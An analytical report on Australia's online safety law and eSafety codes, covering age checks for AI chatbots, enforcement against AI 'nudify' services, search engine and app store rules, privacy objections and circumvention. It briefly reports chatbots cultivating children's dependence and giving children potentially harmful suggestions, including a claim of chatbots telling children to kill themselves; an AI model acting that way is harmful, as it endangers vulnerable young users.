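Political censorship is a weak objection to a rule about chatbots that cultivate a child's dependence, but vagueness is a stronger one, for the reasons above. The rule also burdens adults, because protecting only children gives companies a reason to find out which users are children. Mallesons noted that distinguishing users by age is difficult in practice.

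The government needed the Greens' support to pass the bill in the Senate, and the two reached a deal on 24 November. The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23, and the House gave final approval on 25 November by 97 to 43, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reported. The Greens' changes included a higher maximum penalty and a right for individuals to sue. None of the changes that ABC News and Information Age describe alters Chaney's wording.

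The right to sue may matter more for emotional dependence than the penalty does. A family can describe how a child withdrew from other people, and could sue without waiting for the regulator to act. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original bill was designed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to claim compensation afterwards (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The communications minister said low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website, would fall outside the law (So, 2026). Nomi had only seven staff, but it would be hard to call a companion service low-risk because its staff is small.

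Reports of the maximum penalty differ. According to ABC News, the Greens had it raised from A$109 million to 5 per cent of global revenue, and Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, also gives 5 per cent. Information Age gives A$109 million "or up to 5 per cent". For the largest technology companies the difference is unimportant, because 5 per cent exceeds A$109 million once revenue passes A$2.18 billion:

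A$109 million ÷ 0.05 = A$2.18 billion

If the maximum penalty were only a percentage of revenue, a companion company with A$20 million in revenue would face at most A$1 million, far less than the A$54.6 million a court can impose for disobeying a direction under the codes. A law meant to toughen penalties would then weaken them for the small companies that specialise in companions. Keeping the fixed sum as an alternative would avoid this, so Information Age's version is more plausible.

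The new law supersedes the industry codes, according to Information Age. Under the September draft, it would also replace the Expectations, which were the basis for the October notices. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the new law if his party wins the 2028 election. The codes would already have lapsed by then under the draft's timetable, so chatbot companies could be subject to neither the law nor the codes unless a repeal revived or replaced the codes.

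## Enforcement and age checks in practice

eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* sets out the regulator's priorities for 2026. They were AI chatbots that can generate sexually explicit or other harmful material, the largest and riskiest pornography providers, and "gatekeepers" such as search engines and app stores. eSafety said it would pursue systemic failures, not single cases of a child seeing something unsuitable. Children themselves face no penalty.

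eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists three actions under the codes. Two concerned "nudify" services, which use AI to turn photographs of real people into sexual images, and the third concerned a service that eSafety has not described. None is known to involve a companion chatbot or a general assistant.

### Directions to two nudify services

On 19 May 2026, ten weeks after the chatbot rules took effect, the Commissioner directed one of Australia's most popular nudify services to comply with the code for designated internet services. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* classes the service as a Tier 1 generative AI service and lists two breaches. The provider should have checked users' ages before letting them generate pornography (measure 10.1) and before letting them view pornography on the service (measure 10.19).

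The provider had 14 days to comply. According to eSafety (2026), the site was receiving nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month by March, and the Argentina-based company had not responded when eSafety first contacted it.

On 26 June, eSafety announced that the service and two associated ones had since withdrawn from Australia (MLex, *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says*, 2026). According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, Australians could still see the landing pages, but the content was blurred and they could not log in. The services said they would stay offline until they had appropriate age checks. eSafety did not say when they withdrew, so it is unclear whether the provider met the deadline.

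eSafety's second direction, the *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), is dated 16 June and gave another provider until 16 July to fix breaches of the same two measures. By 26 June the provider had promised to comply within three weeks. eSafety does not appear to have announced whether the provider complied.

In June eSafety said that Australia's seven most used nudify services had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The seven appear to be the three that had just withdrawn, the one that had so far only promised to comply, and three that a British company used to run. The last three left Australia in late 2025, after eSafety acted under a first-phase standard, and later returned with a new owner and age checks.

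Age checks do little about the main harm that nudify services cause, because the codes do not stop an adult who passes the check from making a sexual image of a colleague without her consent. The Digital Duty of Care Act deals with this more directly. It lets the Commissioner issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to generate fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

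### The November action and the courts

On 6 November 2026, eSafety took action against a provider under the code for relevant electronic services, such as messaging and gaming. The provider had not carried out risk assessments and failed to give eSafety its risk profile and reasoning on request. eSafety withheld the provider's name on public safety grounds and did not say what kind of service it was or whether a chatbot was involved.

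The case is still relevant to chatbot companies because the duty to answer such a request comes from the Head Terms, which also apply to them. eSafety has now shown that it asks companies to justify their ratings and treats a failure to answer as a breach.

eSafety has announced no penalty or court case under the codes. The cases that have gone further concern the older rules on unlawful material. eSafety is in court with Telegram, mainly over pro-terror content, and Roblox has given undertakings about contact between adults and children. In August 2026 X Corp won a Federal Court ruling that a platform cannot belong to two service categories at once, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026). That case also concerned a standard. It may matter less for the codes, whose drafters had already written a separate code for messaging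 on social media.

Some chatbot companies acted before eSafety took any enforcement action. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* describes a Reuters survey of 50 AI services, taken a week before the March deadline. Nine had introduced or announced age assurance, and another 11 had blanket content filters or planned to block all Australians. ChatGPT, Replika and Claude had begun to introduce checks or filters, while Grok was a prominent exception.

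Twenty out of 50 is only 40 per cent, although Biometric Update described AI companies as "mostly" complying. That description fits the best-known services better than the rest. The other 30 were not necessarily about to break the code, since a low-risk chatbot needs no age check, but eSafety would have good reason to ask their providers how they had assessed the risk.

### What counts as an age check

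The codes let each company choose how to check users' ages. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) repeats the examples in the Head Terms: photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks, digital identity wallets, confirmation by a parent, and AI that estimates age from other data about the user. A company may also rely on a check made by another business. If it can reasonably infer from existing data that someone is an adult (for instance, because the account is very old), it may not need to ask.

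Self-declared ages and contract terms are not enough on their own to meet the age-check requirements. A company that accepts only government identification will probably also fail to meet them. The codes do not prohibit that, but eSafety considers it unfair to people who lack documents.

eSafety sets no minimum accuracy. Companies decide what rate of error is acceptable given their risks and users, and they should be able to report their error rates. The government's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested a range of products for verifying, estimating and inferring age. eSafety encourages companies to consider the trial's findings, but it has not turned any error rate into a requirement.

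Lisa Given, a professor of information sciences at RMIT University, gave a rough figure in Information Age's *Search engine age checking rules begin in Australia*. She said facial age estimation is typically wrong by one to three years, so a 16-year-old could pass as an adult and a 19-year-old could fail. A company can let fewer children through by adding a buffer, for example by accepting only people whose estimated age is at least 21. If no estimate were ever wrong by more than three years, this would keep out every child:

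17 + 3 = 20

But a 23-year-old could also get an estimate of 20, and would then have to prove her age another way. Since Given's figure is a typical error and not a maximum, some children would still get through. A wider buffer would stop more of them but inconvenience more adults.

Repeated attempts make errors more serious. While enforcing the separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s, eSafety found that some platforms let children retry the same check until it put them at 16 or over, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. Suppose a check wrongly passes one child in ten, and a child may try five times. If each attempt were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be:

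1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent

The real figure would probably be lower, because the same face tends to get similar estimates. But a product's accuracy in a single test is a poor measure of how well it works on a site that allows unlimited attempts.

### Search engines and app stores

Search engines have had to blur some results since 27 December 2025 and check account holders' ages since 27 June 2026. What people see depends on whether they have logged in.

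| Who is searching | Pornography and high-impact violence in results |
|---|---|
| Anyone not logged in | Blurred by default, with no age check |
| A logged-in adult | Not blurred, unless the user chooses it |
| A logged-in user who is probably a child | Filtered by default at the highest safety setting |

The rule that a helpline must come first in searches about suicide also covers searches about disordered eating, according to eSafety.

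Google lets users prove their age with government identification, a credit card, or a selfie that the company PrivateID analyses. Many people who have had Google or Microsoft accounts for years will never see a check, because the companies probably already know they are adults. Neither company answered Information Age's questions about the checks, and eSafety did not respond in time when asked whether search engines were complying. Yahoo, which takes its results from Bing, said that the code did not apply to it but that it followed most of the measures.

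The main gap is that search engines do not check the ages of people who have not logged in. According to Given, a child can still click on a blurred result and reach the site behind it, and turning off the filter remains easy. eSafety responds that the codes work in layers, so a pornography site must check ages even if the search engine has not. This protection fails if a child finds even one pornography site that does not obey the code.

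Since 9 September 2026, app stores have had to stop children from downloading apps rated 18+. If a store does not already know a user's age, it may have to ask for proof. This helps with companion chatbots only when the app is rated 18+, so the duty to ensure that apps are properly rated matters as much as the age check. The app store code does not require stores to keep testing and monitoring their age checks, whereas Tier 1 chatbot providers must do so.

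The legal deadlines seem to have stayed in place, but it is harder to tell whether every company met them. Google's search checks were available when the June rules began, and both Apple and Google had put some age checks in their app stores by then. It is less clear whether Microsoft's search checks were ready in June, or whether the two app stores fully met their duty in September. eSafety's published list includes no action against any of the three companies. In June, however, eSafety was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their obligations over nudify apps and sites.

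### Aylo's withdrawal

The best-known company to pull back from Australia was Aylo, which owns Pornhub, RedTube, YouPorn and Tube8. eSafety says Aylo and other pornography providers took part in drafting the codes. But when the codes took effect in March 2026, Aylo chose to offer only "safe for work" material on its free Australian services instead of checking users' ages. Biometric Update reported that Aylo had blocked Australians entirely, but the same article quotes a statement from eSafety that describes a narrower withdrawal.

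Aylo has also blocked users in more than 20 American states, France and the United Kingdom. It has reportedly urged Apple, Google and Microsoft to check ages on the device or in the app store, so that one check could serve many sites. eSafety's guidance encourages companies to accept age information from devices and app stores where it is available. This approach would also move the cost and responsibility from Aylo to other companies.

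eSafety called the withdrawal "ultimately a business decision". That is correct, since the codes allowed Aylo to keep serving adults. But adults who used its free sites lost access to lawful material all the same, and a regulator could have foreseen this from what Aylo had done elsewhere.

### Is the evidence of harm strong enough?

Age checks burden adults, so critics have asked whether chatbots harm children enough to justify them. *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that there was little Australian evidence of such harm. Its best example is the education minister's claim that chatbots were bullying children and telling them to kill themselves, which he made at the launch of a bullying review that did not mention chatbots.

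This criticism was fair in October 2025, before eSafety had surveyed children about chatbots. The 2026 survey partly addresses it, because a small share of children reported potentially harmful suggestions. This is better evidence than the regulator had when it registered the codes, though it doesn't measure actual injury.

AEI also denies that the Commissioner is an impartial regulator, describing her as a public servant who carries out a popular government policy. The government calls her independent. Companies have some protection from a bad decision because they can ask eSafety to reconsider a direction they receive or take it to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

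### Privacy and adults' access

Digital Rights Watch's *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026) argues that an invasion of privacy must be demonstrably necessary and effective, and that age verification is neither. It adds that people can replace a stolen password but not a stolen face. Given made the milder point that some users will feel uncomfortable providing a selfie, even though Google says it deletes the image once PrivateID has estimated their age.

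eSafety replies that no code requires government identification or gives the government any user's information. Companies must follow privacy law and consider whether the intrusion is proportionate, and eSafety does not expect them to keep personal information as a record of each check. These are sensible limits, and they answer the fear of a government register of pornography users. They are less reassuring about a careless or dishonest company, because a user cannot see whether it really deleted her photograph.

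Stopping people from evading the checks can also mean collecting more data. eSafety suggests that companies look for irregular activity using behavioural signals, device data and "persistent identifiers", and compare a user's declared location with their apparent location. Doing all this would make the checks harder to evade, but the company would also be monitoring every adult who uses the service.

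Digital Rights Watch would prefer the government to stop companies from profiling their users. A Senate committee that examined the search engine code made a related recommendation, to ban platforms from exploiting children's data. The government agreed in principle and pointed to a children's privacy code due by December 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). None of the committee's four recommendations would have changed the search engine code.

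Digital Rights Watch warns that search engines will hide harmless material to avoid large fines. It says that Google and Bing image searches do not return Gustave Courbet's nude painting *L'Origine du monde*. This is a good example, but the group does not show that the code caused the omission. It also overstates the threat of fines, since a company risks one only if it disobeys a direction. Still, a cautious company may well filter too much, because wrongly hiding a painting is unlikely to get it into trouble.

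eSafety's reply is that adults keep full access to lawful material, though some will have to prove their age. Its guidance also tells companies to avoid blocking too much and to let users challenge a decision, preferably with a person involved in the review. Some public fears went further than the rules do. People can still search without showing identification, as AAP's *Googling without ID is not banned under new regulations* explained.

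### Circumvention and displacement

Digital Rights Watch argues that age checks push young people to use VPNs. It says VPN use in the United Kingdom rose by 6,430 per cent under its Online Safety Act, but gives no source. That would multiply use by about 65, which is impossible for the whole population if more than 1.5 per cent of people already used a VPN. The figure more likely describes a brief surge or one company's sales. The group gives no figure for Australia.

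Australia's under-16 social media ban offers some indirect evidence of how well age checks work. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 per cent in late 2025 to 42.1 per cent in March and April 2026. In the second survey, 81.5 per cent had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, but not all of them were evading the ban, because it restricts accounts and some platforms work without one. The fall in account ownership is better evidence, and it suggests that age checks can reduce children's access without coming close to ending it.

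eSafety does not claim that they can. Inman Grant has said that age assurance is "by no means a silver bullet" and that regulators need to keep adding friction. eSafety also says that the codes aim above all to prevent accidental exposure, especially of young children. In its research, one in three young people who had seen online pornography had first come across it by accident before the age of 13. Blurred search results could help such children even if every determined 16-year-old had a VPN. The same defence works less well for companion chatbots, which children usually seek out on purpose.

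Digital Rights Watch also expects age checks to push young people towards less safe sites. Biometric Update notes that visits to sites such as Pornhub had been falling, but traffic figures for a single company cannot show whether people stopped watching pornography, used a VPN or went elsewhere.

After three of the most visited nudify services left Australia in late 2025, traffic to another one rose sharply. It had nearly 40,000 Australian visits in March, and eSafety later put the monthly figure at 50,000. Some users probably moved there from the closed services, although growing interest in nudify tools would have produced the same rise. eSafety pursued that service too in May, but pursuing each replacement can reduce overall use only if each is harder to find than the last.
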